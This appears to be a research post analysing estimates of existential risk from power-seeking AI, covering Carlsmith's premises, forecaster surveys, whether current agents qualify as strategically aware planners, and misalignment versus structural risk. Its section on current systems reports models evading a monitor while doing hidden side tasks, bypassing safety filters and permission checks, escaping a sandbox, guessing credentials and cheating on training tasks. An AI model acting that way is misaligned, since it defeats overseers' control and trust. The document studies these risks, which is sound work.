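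Strategic awareness shares premise 1 with capability and planning, so it has no separate factor in Carlsmith's multiplication. To use invented figures, his 65 percent for that premise could break down as 85 percent for capability, 85 percent for planning given capability, and 90 percent for awareness given both. Someone uncomfortable with such high figures who wrote 75 percent for all three would get 42 percent for the premise. If the other credences stayed the same, the total would fall from 5.1 to about 3.3 percent, although nothing about the world had changed.

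So the multiple-stage fallacy can't explain much of the awareness requirement's effect on Carlsmith's figure. If anything, his argument may have the opposite problem, because it packs three conditions into one premise and readers may not notice how much they are granting.

The multiple-stage fallacy can also work in reverse, as the title of the forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* suggests. Someone who lists ten independent routes to catastrophe and gives each a modest-looking 3 percent will arrive at a total of about 26 percent. Replacing Carlsmith's premises with a long list of things that could go wrong therefore exchanges a bias toward low estimates for a bias toward high ones.

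Soares suggests also estimating the chance of survival by asking what it would require. Carlsmith's appendix restates his argument as one about things going well, but in that version humanity survives if any one of several things happens, which raises the estimated chance of survival. Suppose instead that survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture. Someone who gave these 50, 75 and 60 percent would get a 22.5 percent chance of survival. Soares says these are not his numbers. Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but pointed out that people might survive without all three, so the calculation works only if each condition is necessary.

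### What the reviewers did with the six premises

Open Philanthropy asked several people to review Carlsmith's draft, and he collected their probabilities in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Their overall estimates for catastrophe by 2070 range from 0.00002 percent (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77 percent (Soares). This range is much larger than any plausible effect of wording.

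Nine reviewers gave a credence for every one of the six premises. For eight of them, the overall figure is within a point of the product of the six. They presumably got it by multiplying, so their answers can't show whether the premises changed their minds. The exception is Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, whose credences multiply to about 44 percent but who gave 65 percent overall. He was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, and the 21-point gap may reflect that, or routes to catastrophe outside the premises, or both.

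Eli Lifland, another forecaster, went further and estimated the total risk separately from the premises. His credences in the six premises (65, 90, 75, 90, 80 and 95 percent) multiply to 30 percent, and he put the probability of any existential catastrophe caused by AI at roughly 35 to 40 percent. The premises therefore omit 5 to 10 points of risk, or 14 to 25 percent of his total. Carlsmith's allowance of a point or two for power-seeking outside his premises is a similar share of a much smaller total.

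Lifland's main objection is that Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask whether some particular AI system will disempower humanity, rather than the harder question of whether the world can reach a safe state, in which nobody deploys a system that would. If 50 developers each had an independent 98 percent chance of never deploying such a system, the probability that all 50 would succeed would be only 36 percent. A reader who thought about one developer at a time could easily miss how low the combined probability is.

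Carlsmith agreed that a state in which no actor deploys such a system is important, but thought that estimating the chance of a good future would involve too many other factors, such as human misuse of AI and disasters unrelated to AI. Lifland answered that one could still ask which states would be stable enough to avoid catastrophe.

The reviewers may not have been judging the same kind of AI system. Lifland wanted a clearer account of strategic awareness, and Thorstad wanted to know how much a system would have to understand. Soares used his own category, roughly systems capable of chains of thought long and deep enough to do things like design deadly nanotechnology. He expects any AI systems that kill us to be strategically aware, so adding Carlsmith's condition would barely lower his number.

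### The superforecasters

In 2023, the forecasting company Good Judgment put Carlsmith's premises to superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events. They first answered alone, then discussed the questions as a team, and gave their final forecasts in May. Carlsmith describes the results in a post on the exercise:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
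| 1. APS systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment of nearly everyone | 40% | 5% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the figures above | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Overall probability given | 5% | 1% |

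The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, giving them a joint probability of 42 percent, compared with his 21 percent. They were far more optimistic about the remaining three. They gave high probabilities to premises 1 and 2, the two that the awareness condition affects. Even if they had given both 100 percent, the product of their medians would have risen only from about 0.2 to 0.3 percent, so the awareness condition evidently did little to lower their estimate of this kind of catastrophe. The six premises did not cover systems without strategic awareness, so these estimates don't show whether the superforecasters would have worried about them.

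The gap between 0.2 and 1 percent arises partly because the product of the medians can differ from the median of people's products. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises 80 and 10 percent, a second gives them 10 and 80, and a third gives them 10 and 10. Their products are 8, 8 and 1 percent, with a median of 8. But the median for each premise is 10 percent, and those medians multiply to 1 percent. People who are pessimistic about different premises can therefore make the group look more optimistic than most of its members are. The forecasters may also have given overall figures that did not match their own credences in the premises.

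Good Judgment's survey asked respondents whether multiplying the premises' probabilities gave a noticeably different answer from estimating the same catastrophe directly, and in which direction, but Carlsmith's post does not report their answers.

He says the results changed his views only somewhat. The forecasters' written arguments had not persuaded him much, he was unsure how far to trust good short-term forecasters on such distant questions, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people worry less than he does. He also sees premise 6 as largely an ethical question, where a good forecasting record counts for less.

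The superforecasters also answered a separate question, and their answer was 6 percent. It is tempting to read this as showing that the premises had cut their estimate from 6 to 1, but the two questions differ in almost every respect:

| | Six premises | Separate question |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | APS systems | AGI |
| Deadline for the catastrophe | 2070 | 2200 |
| What forecasters had to suppose | Nothing | That AGI exists by 2070 |
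| How it happens | Misaligned systems seek power | People lose control of AGI |
| Answer | 1% | 6% |

The supposition that AGI will exist by 2070 accounts for much of the difference. The superforecasters gave this a 40 percent chance, and 40 percent of 6 percent is 2.4 percent, a rough figure because it again multiplies medians. A similar supposition had a large effect in a 2022 tournament. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, superforecasters there more than quadrupled their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 when they supposed that AGI, or AI with similarly transformative effects, would arrive by 2070.

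The remaining gap is between 2.4 percent on the separate question and 1 percent on the six-step estimate. The separate question covered 130 more years, and loss of control is a broader category than misaligned power-seeking because it need not involve a system that understands power. Forecasters may also give higher numbers when they don't have to work through six steps. The extra years alone might explain the gap, but we can't tell from these results which explanations are right.

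### What people forget when a branch is missing

A long list of premises can also lower an estimate by making people forget whatever is not on it. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested this in *Fault Trees* using the example of a car that won't start. Participants saw a diagram of possible causes and divided the probability among them. The full version had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine trouble, and vandalism) and a seventh for all other problems.

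Other participants saw a diagram that left out the starting system, the ignition and vandalism, so those causes now belonged under "all other problems". People who saw the full diagram had given those three causes and "all other problems" a combined total of about 47 percent, but those who saw the shorter diagram gave "all other problems" only 14 percent. When the researchers removed the other three named branches instead, the figure for "all other problems" should have been 61 percent but was 23 percent. Professional mechanics also made too little allowance for the missing causes.

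The participants noticed that something was missing, because they raised the figure for other problems, but they raised it by far too little. The small increase may have been partly reasonable, since people may assume that whoever drew the diagram included the most important causes. A reader of Carlsmith's report could make the same assumption about his premises, even though he warns that they leave things out.

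A reader who multiplies the probabilities of the six premises and then adds an allowance for all other kinds of AI catastrophe will probably add too little, if the car experiment is a guide. The definition of an APS system directs attention to machines that understand power, so the reader may not think of purchasing software that ends up running the food supply. Carlsmith is in a better position because he had thought of several missing branches and named them. But his allowance of one or two points was still a quick judgement about a residual category, and people in the experiment judged such categories badly.

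Tripling everyone's allowance to correct for this would be a mistake. The participants knew a good deal about cars, and the researchers could compare their answers with those of people who had seen the full diagram, but no one has a full diagram of AI catastrophes.

Tversky and Koehler (1994) offered an explanation for results like these in *Support Theory*. On their account, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events. Each description has a certain amount of "support", meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it, and the judged probability of A as against B is

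P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

where s stands for support. If someone splits a general description into specific ones, the total support usually goes up, because the details remind people of possibilities they would have missed or make those possibilities more vivid. For an event described generally as A, and described specifically as "B or C", the theory therefore holds that

s(A) ≤ s(B) + s(C)

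In one of their studies, students put the probability that an American who had died that year had died of natural causes at 58 percent on average. When heart disease, cancer and other natural causes were judged separately, the averages added up to 73 percent. The total for unnatural causes rose from 32 to 53 percent when the researchers split them into accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes. The true figures were about 92 percent for natural causes and 8 percent for unnatural ones, so spelling out the details made the estimate for natural causes more accurate and the estimate for unnatural causes less accurate.

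Kaufman describes the same inconsistency in his reply to Yudkowsky. Someone might estimate a 50 percent chance of war, but also a 50 percent chance of war with Russia and a 50 percent chance of war with China. Unless the two wars would always happen together, these estimates can't all be right, and the error may be in either the general estimate or the specific ones.

Support theory implies that the probability people give to omitted risks will depend heavily on how those risks are described. They will give little to "other kinds of AI catastrophe", more to a vivid story about a city that can't be fed without software nobody can change, and more still to a list of five such stories. The highest number isn't necessarily the best. A reader who thinks Carlsmith's estimate neglects blind selection should also ask whether a good story about blind selection has made it seem likelier than it is.

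### Wider and narrower questions in surveys

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, is structured like the car diagram, with five named scenarios and "other". Takeover by misaligned systems received half of the probability, but might have received less if the list had been longer. None of the named scenarios is a pure case of blind selection. Christiano's measurement story comes closest, and someone who feared the purchasing agents would have had to put them there or under "other". So the survey can't show how much weight researchers would give blind selection if it were listed.

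A larger survey suggests that adding a condition can sometimes raise an estimate. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Some gave a probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and their median was 5 percent. Others answered a narrower question, in which the cause was people's inability to control advanced AI systems, and their median was 10 percent.

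Every catastrophe that fits the narrower question also fits the broader one, so the estimate for the narrower question should be no higher. It is most likely higher because "inability to control" gives people a mechanism to imagine, as support theory would predict. But different people answered the two questions, and many respondents to such surveys choose round numbers, so a modest difference in opinion can move a median from 5 to 10 percent. The averages were much closer, at about 16 percent for the broader question and 19 percent for the narrower one.

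Neither wording mentions planning, awareness or power-seeking. Both would count a catastrophe caused by blind selection if the outcome was permanent and severe enough. The 5 percent here and the 5 percent in Carlsmith's report therefore shouldn't be treated as agreement.

Some respondents may never have encountered the argument that the awareness condition belongs to. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence. The other 79 percent may well have had something other than a power-seeking planner in mind when asked about AI catastrophe in general.

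The breadth of the question mattered even more in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute study that brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks in 2023. At the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of outcomes, including major falls in population and very low well-being, the worried group gave 40 percent and the sceptics gave 30 percent.

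The sceptics' figure rose 250-fold, which makes it hard to say they think AI is safe. The new question had both a later deadline and a broader outcome, so it is not clear how much each change contributed. The sceptics also expected change to be slow. Their median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the worried group. A gradual loss of influence that no machine planned would fit this view better than a sudden takeover, although their 30 percent also covers many other outcomes. The study also found that sceptics tended to doubt theoretical arguments with many steps, so they may distrust a six-premise argument whatever its premises are.

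Even the format of the answer can change people's estimates. Members of the public have given a median estimate of existential risk of 5 percent in one version of a question and 1 in 15 million in another, depending on whether they answered in percentages or odds and on which examples they saw. Ezra Karger, an economist who works on these studies, said in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers don't yet know how to elicit forecasts of low-probability events.

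### The experiment nobody seems to have run

All these comparisons change several things at once. The superforecasters' two questions differ in the kind of AI, the deadline and the route to catastrophe. The two wordings in the 2023 survey differ over control rather than awareness. No study appears to have changed only the awareness condition and measured the effect on the estimate.

The closest thing to a test of this happened by accident. One of Good Judgment's superforecasters, an AI expert, gave two forecasts, one for each of two readings of "strategic awareness". Carlsmith averaged them because the pair was distorting the median in the published spreadsheet. The meaning of the term mattered enough to this forecaster to give two answers, but one person's response to an ambiguity can't show how most people would respond to dropping the condition.

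A proper test would randomly assign forecasters to four groups. The first two would estimate the same six premises, except that one group's version would leave strategic awareness out of the definition of the systems. The third would estimate the total risk of AI catastrophe directly, and the fourth would do so after reading a description of blind selection. Comparing the groups would show how much of the effect came from the strategic-awareness condition and how much from being reminded of blind selection.

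The study would need many people. Estimates from Carlsmith's reviewers differed by a factor of several million, and in groups of ten or twenty, one very optimistic or pessimistic member could change the result more than the awareness condition did. Researchers could avoid this problem by asking each person to answer both versions, but people who see both are likely to adjust their answers until they match, as Carlsmith did with his own.

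## Do current AI systems already meet the premise?

In 2021, Carlsmith thought existing AI systems were "some combination of non-agentic-planning and strategically unaware". He said this might only reflect what people could build at the time, but might also indicate which kinds of system would matter most economically. By February 2025 the systems had improved, and he wrote that existing AI agents "already satisfy many" of the prerequisites for power-seeking that he listed that month.

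He expected later agents to satisfy most of the others by default. Companies want AI that can finish a week-long coding project or help a business grow over five years, and a system can't do either without making plans and following them through. He was less sure whether such agents would consider plans for going rogue, or care about outcomes far enough in the future to want power.

His remark doesn't settle whether today's agents are APS systems, because the 2025 list differs from the 2021 definition. The evidence is also much stronger for some parts of that definition than for others.

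### Capability

Carlsmith's capability condition requires a system to outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, and to automate those tasks almost fully. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours and finds that horizons double about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

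The growth rate is more reliable than the 27-hour estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, forum user ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by at most 10 percent. But a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, so a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

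Models have also done work that few people could do. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's newest model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it in a form that a computer can check.

Models do much worse when answers are hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. In another test, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that its newest model still shows "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in biology.

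Everyday work also seems harder for models than benchmarks suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on METR's measure with data from inside AI companies. The estimated length of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time is 33 times OpenAI's figure for its own work and 41 times Google's.

These are strong objections to the idea that AI can already replace a research laboratory, but Carlsmith's condition is less demanding, because a system can meet it through one kind of task. Whether current systems meet it depends mostly on what that task includes. The best current models probably qualify if engineering means writing software to a clear specification, but they don't yet if it includes deciding what is worth building.

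### Planning

The case that current systems can plan is the most straightforward. Carlsmith's definition doesn't require permanent goals, so a system that plans only after somebody gives it a task still counts. An agent that completes a day-long software project has to choose steps for their expected results, notice when something fails and try another approach, which is "close enough" to planning by his standard.

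The best reason for doubt is that a model's written reasoning may not determine its behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results from a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. An early version of the model sometimes reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action when the tool's output suggested it had already decided to. A transcript full of careful planning is therefore weak evidence that the model is planning. Finished work, such as working software, is better evidence because a plan that only looks good won't produce it.

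Anthropic's staff also saw the model make clear strategic mistakes, such as repeating actions that weren't working. It can still plan, but these mistakes make it worse at planning than its human colleagues.

### Knowing about power and using that knowledge

Leading models can give good answers to both of Carlsmith's test questions, about having more computing power and about resisting shutdown. But strategic awareness requires a system to use such knowledge in making plans, and there is much less evidence that current models do this.

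Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers supplied the goal. In a test called SHADE-Arena, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and told it to complete both without arousing the suspicion of a second model that was monitoring it. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 16 to 17 percent of attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning, and in about 25 percent when it couldn't. In a similar test on real Linux computers, where side tasks included stealing a credential and weakening a firewall, it succeeded 1.6 to 2.1 times as often as an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic had searched for the instructions that worked best, so these rates apply to a model that somebody is trying to misuse. They show that the model can plan around people's control over it, but they don't show that it would do so without being told to.

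Models also act on knowledge of their own situation without any such instruction. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 percent of the transcripts from Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity suggested both that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35 percent.

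This is situational awareness, which is not the same as understanding power. It's also unclear how this awareness affects behaviour, and cheema criticises Anthropic for not estimating the effect. The examples from Mythos 5.1 are mixed. In one long simulated conversation, the model gave sensible support to a user who had become dependent on it, while its internal activity represented the exchange as a graded exercise. In other transcripts, it treated the environment as fake and took an unauthorised action that the test had made possible.

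The most relevant evidence is of models gaining access nobody gave them. When Anthropic monitored its own use of Mythos 5.1, it found that in fewer than 0.01 percent of the monitored outputs, the model worked around safety filters, overstated what a user had authorised, or started other agents with their permission checks turned off. In all of these cases, the model was working to finish the user's task. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a flaw to read files outside its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in.

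Access to files and permissions is a small form of power, so a system that takes it because it helps with a job is doing what Carlsmith's argument predicts, on a small scale. But training could have produced the same behaviour as a habit. Anthropic discovered that some of its training exercises had accidentally rewarded guessing credentials, and the guessing spread to other exercises. This was blind selection, because training reinforced a behaviour that gains access whether or not the model understood what access was for. Anthropic removed the faulty exercises from later training runs.

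One way to tell whether a model seeks access deliberately or out of habit is to check whether it does so only when access would be useful. Mythos 5.1 was slightly more willing than another recent model, Opus 5, to bypass steps that needed human approval, but less likely to probe its limits when the task gave it no reason to. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model is overeager to finish its tasks rather than seeking control for its own sake. This is somewhat reassuring about the model's motives, but it also makes strategic awareness more likely, because the model appears to seek access as a means to an end.

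Anthropic's monitoring found no strategic deception over long periods. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judges it very unlikely that its models have severe misalignment it has missed, but adds that the models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Even if that judgement is right, the models could be strategically aware without wanting power enough to seek it.

Today's best agents probably meet Carlsmith's 2021 definition on a generous reading but not on a strict one. The case that they meet it is weakest on their judgement in open-ended work and their use of knowledge about power in plans of any size.

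### The updated estimate

Premise 1 requires only that APS systems become possible and affordable by 2070. If current systems nearly qualify after five years of progress, it would be strange to assign much probability to no system qualifying in the next 44 years. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, probably in large part because AI is helping with the research. Outsiders can't fully check this estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

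In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down, partly because of METR's estimate. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones. Even if that happens 20 years later than they expect, premise 1 would come true more than 20 years before its deadline.

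Premise 2 has become more likely too. Carlsmith suggested that the lack of planning and awareness in 2021's systems might be a sign that the economy would not want these abilities. By the same reasoning, the fact that companies now compete to sell agents is some evidence that it does. This is still uncertain, because governments might ban such agents or firms might come to prefer narrower tools.

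Suppose someone now gives premise 1 a probability of 99 percent and premise 2 a probability of 98. Together they come to 97 percent, compared with 52 percent in 2021. With Carlsmith's other four credences unchanged, the product is

97% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 9.6%

That is nearly double his 5.1 percent, but even if these two premises were certain, the product would be only 9.9 percent. Carlsmith's own estimate passed 10 percent in May 2022, so he must have raised at least one of the later credences as well, unless he was also counting risks outside the six premises.

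The source of the omitted risk changes more than its size. The table uses the same three kinds of world as before and the same purely illustrative rates of catastrophe from unaware systems.

| World by 2070 | Share in 2021 | Share now | Points added now, low rates | Points added now, high rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems not feasible | 35% | 1% | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Feasible, no strong incentives | 13% | 2% | 0.10 | 0.40 |
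| Feasible, strong incentives | 52% | 97% | 0.97 | 9.70 |
| Omitted risk from unaware systems | | | about 1.1 | about 10.1 |
| Total with the 9.6 | | | about 10.7 | about 19.7 |

With the 2021 shares, worlds where APS systems were infeasible or unwanted accounted for two-thirds of the omitted risk in the low case and nearly half in the high case. They now account for about a tenth in the low case and less than a twentieth in the high case. Almost all the omitted risk now comes from systems without strategic awareness in worlds that also contain strategically aware systems.

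In such a world, the purchasing agents would probably understand power and still spread only because of their file format.

### Would the later credences stay the same?

The assumption that premises 3 to 6 stay fixed is probably false. Carlsmith's 40 percent for premise 3, on the difficulty of building safe APS systems, is an average over worlds where such systems arrive in the 2020s and worlds where they arrive in the 2060s. Someone who learns that APS systems are arriving early should give the early worlds more weight. If less time to prepare makes safety harder, the 40 percent should rise.

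Experience with real systems could raise or lower estimates of AI catastrophe. Mythos 5.1 successfully cheated in about 0.06 percent of a large set of coding exercises during training, compared with at least 0.12 percent for every earlier Claude model Anthropic tested. But Anthropic also raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after models misbehaved in cybersecurity tests.

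If the probability of premise 3 rose to 50 percent, the product would be 12.0 percent, and if it fell to 30 percent, the product would be 7.2 percent. Either change in the product is more than twice the total omitted risk in the low case.

Switching between loose and strict definitions is a risk here too. Carlsmith's definition includes some systems that might not threaten anyone even in large numbers, and he asked readers to remember this when choosing probabilities. Anyone who calls premise 1 true because today's agents barely qualify should consider both what such agents would do and what much stronger ones might do by 2070.

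### What aware systems would do to blind selection

The rate of catastrophe from unaware systems now matters more, because each percentage point of that rate in the third kind of world adds 0.97 points to the total instead of 0.52. If aware systems cut the high rate from 10 to 5 percent, the omitted risk would fall from 10.1 to about 5.3 points. If they raised it to 15 percent, the omitted risk would be about 15 points.

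They could lower it by making dependence easier to undo. Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 has helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. A model that can move a company's records to a new system in a week removes much of the advantage the purchasing agents get from their unreadable format. Capable models could also trace which suppliers a city would lose if the agents stopped working.

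But they could also speed up selection. If AI doubles the pace of AI research, firms will replace their agents more often, and variants that happen to make people dependent will have more chances to spread. Models also do best at work where success is easy to measure, so firms will probably hand over that work first and choose agents using those measurements, which don't capture dependence on a supplier.

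The two effects may not balance, because different people pay for them. A firm that wants to change its supplier has good reason to pay to move its own records, and every firm has reason to buy a better agent. But no firm has much reason to pay to find out whether the whole city could still function without agents.

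## Is a blind-selection catastrophe misalignment risk or structural risk?

Suppose no firm pays to find out, and the city learns too late that it can't feed itself without its purchasing agents. Some researchers would call this an alignment failure, and others a structural risk. The label influences who works on the problem, since AI companies can align their own systems but can't rewrite the rules of a market. It also influences whose estimate of AI risk includes the case, if anyone's does.

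### What counts as misalignment

Carlsmith calls an AI system's unintended behaviour "misaligned" if it results from problems with the system's objectives. This excludes bugs unrelated to those objectives and harm to society from AI that works exactly as its designers intended. A system can be misaligned without understanding anything. The electrical grid system that supplies only one of its two towns is misaligned whether or not it is strategically aware.

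The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls systems misaligned if they tend to act against the intentions of both their developers and their users. One example is an early chatbot that told a philosophy professor it could blackmail, hack and ruin them, though nobody had intended it to say this. On this definition, a system that helps a user do something its developer forbids is not misaligned, because the user intended it. The purchasing agents aren't misaligned either, if the firms intended only cheap and reliable purchasing.

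Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AI. They say a system is misaligned when it "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developers". They use "know" in an unusually broad sense, so this definition may not exclude blind selection altogether. A system meets the condition if it causes harm for an "intrinsic reason", meaning a factor that the system could in principle predict, and that must therefore be present in the system or in its training. The system need not be able to state the reason, as long as researchers could detect it with a probe, a simple tool trained to read a model's internal activity.

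A loan-scoring program that marks down applicants from a minority group is misaligned in this sense, because some part of it responds to the applicant's group. An AI system that jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral has only made a mistake, because the reason the joke does harm lies outside the system.

One of Shah and colleagues' examples comes close to blind selection. A developer trains a system to trade shares, rewarding it for making money and penalising it when it is caught insider trading. Training may favour a system that "honestly believes" its trades are legitimate, perhaps because it forgets the fraudulent ones. Shah and colleagues still count this system as misaligned, because the fault is in the rewards. They also suggest that part of the model may track whether it will get caught, so the selection might not be entirely blind.

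### What counts as structural risk

In 2019, people who worked on AI policy usually sorted AI's dangers into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that this looks only at the last step before the harm, and used the First World War as an example. On one well-known account, European railway schedules interlocked so tightly that a country had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn largely defensive decisions into a general war. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, but on this account they contributed to the war without being misused or malfunctioning.

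Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask what one would have to change to prevent the harm. People who worry about misuse want to change a malicious person's motives or access, and people who worry about accidents want more careful engineers. From a structural perspective, the risk would often stay about the same even if any one agent behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set it off.

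A single event can have both technical and structural causes. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but that engineers had turned off the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and the chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Either better engineering or less pressure on the engineers might have prevented the death.

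For this reason, the forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, which Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, treats structure as a perspective one can take on any risk. On this view, it makes sense to ask how much a change in incentives would reduce existential risk from AI, but not what proportion of that risk is structural. The post still lists some risks that arise mostly from structural causes, including Christiano's story about systems that optimise what people can measure.

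Shah and colleagues define structural risk as harm from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems that nobody could have averted just by correcting one person's conduct, or by better aligning or securing a single system. No person or AI system intends the harm, and it builds up slowly enough that people have time, in principle, to stop it. Shah and colleagues include the gradual loss of control that Critch, Kulveit and colleagues describe, along with most failures to align many AI systems with many people at once. But they say their categories overlap and that many real cases will be mixtures.

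In a diagram, they describe structural risks as ones where "no single agent is at fault", but that may stop being true as a danger becomes better known. A commenter on the *Clarifications* post listed the degrees of blame that lawyers recognise, from intent through recklessness and negligence to pure accident. The first firms to buy purchasing agents could hardly have known that they were making a city dependent. If the firms then ignored a published study of the danger, their conduct would look more like negligence, though the mechanism would be the same.

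### Active and passive loss of control

Governments more often write about "loss of control". California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both use the term, but *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports finding no common, clear definition of it in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries.

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* divides loss-of-control scenarios into active and passive ones. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes active loss of control as an AI system behaving in ways that undermine human control, and passive loss of control as people ceasing to exercise meaningful oversight. People might do this because competitors are automating too or because they trust the system, and its decisions might eventually become too complex or opaque for anyone to check.

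The purchasing agents are a clear case of passive loss of control. The active/passive division depends on what systems do to people's control, not why they do it, so it differs from the division between misalignment and structural risk. For example, a program that copies itself onto other people's computers because of a bug actively undermines their control without having a faulty objective.

The 2025 edition notes that passive scenarios have been studied particularly little. It also warns against assuming that loss of control must end in catastrophe, since computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. This is somewhat reassuring about self-copying programs but less so about the purchasing agents, because people can cope with viruses on some of their computers more easily than with a lack of food.

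The 2026 edition defines the term differently. Its definition, quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), covers cases where general-purpose AI is outside "anyone's control" and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Whether this covers the purchasing agents depends on how one reads "anyone". Each firm can switch off its own agents, so every agent is under someone's control, but nobody controls the whole population, and switching it all off would starve the city.

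*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts loss of control in its chapter on malfunctions and risks to human autonomy in its chapter on systemic risks. The autonomy section is mostly about individuals, such as people who become emotionally dependent on chatbots, but it also describes a study relevant to blind selection. Clinicians in the study became about 6 percent worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of working with it. If buyers lose their skills in the same way, a city will find it harder to go back to relying on them. But a 6 percent drop is far from leaving nobody able to do the job.

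*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control even if no AI system gains it, and that what humans cannot do matters more than what AI systems can do. By that standard, the city has lost control of its food supply, whether or not anyone or anything else has gained it.

### Four tests and three cases

These definitions yield four questions to ask about any catastrophe:

- Is a system's objective at fault? This is Carlsmith's criterion for misalignment.
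- Does the system know? Shah and colleagues require this, in their broad sense of "know".
- Would aligning each system with its operator have prevented the outcome?
- Which remedy works? Shah and colleagues group risks by the kind of mitigation they need, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend collective norms and institutions for structural risks.

The purchasing agents are one test case. For another, suppose a developer trains an agent to maintain computer networks, and some training exercises accidentally reward it for collecting spare passwords, much as some of Anthropic's exercises rewarded guessing credentials. Once deployed, the agent keeps collecting passwords across thousands of networks until nobody can reliably lock it out, though it has no representation of power and no plan.

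In the last case, a company writes a small AI program that repairs software and reinstalls itself after a crash. A copying error produces a version that also installs itself on other people's machines. The copies vary, and the ones that are hardest to delete spread furthest.

| Test | Password-collecting agent | Purchasing agents | Self-copying program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a system's objective at fault? | Probably, because training rewarded the wrong thing | No, each buys cheaply and reliably as its firm asked | Doubtful, since the fault is in how it copies itself |
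| Does the system know? | Only in the broad sense: the cause is in its training | No, because the harm depends on how many firms use such agents | Only in the broad sense: the cause is in the program |
| Would aligning each system with its operator have prevented it? | Yes | Disputed | Yes before it escaped, but afterwards the copies have no operator |
| Which remedy works? | Better training and testing by the developer | Shared rules on record formats, and a reserve of human buyers | Testing before release, then a joint clean-up |
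| Active or passive loss of control? | Active | Passive | Active |
| Where it belongs | Misalignment | Structural risk | Misalignment in the broad sense, otherwise an accident |

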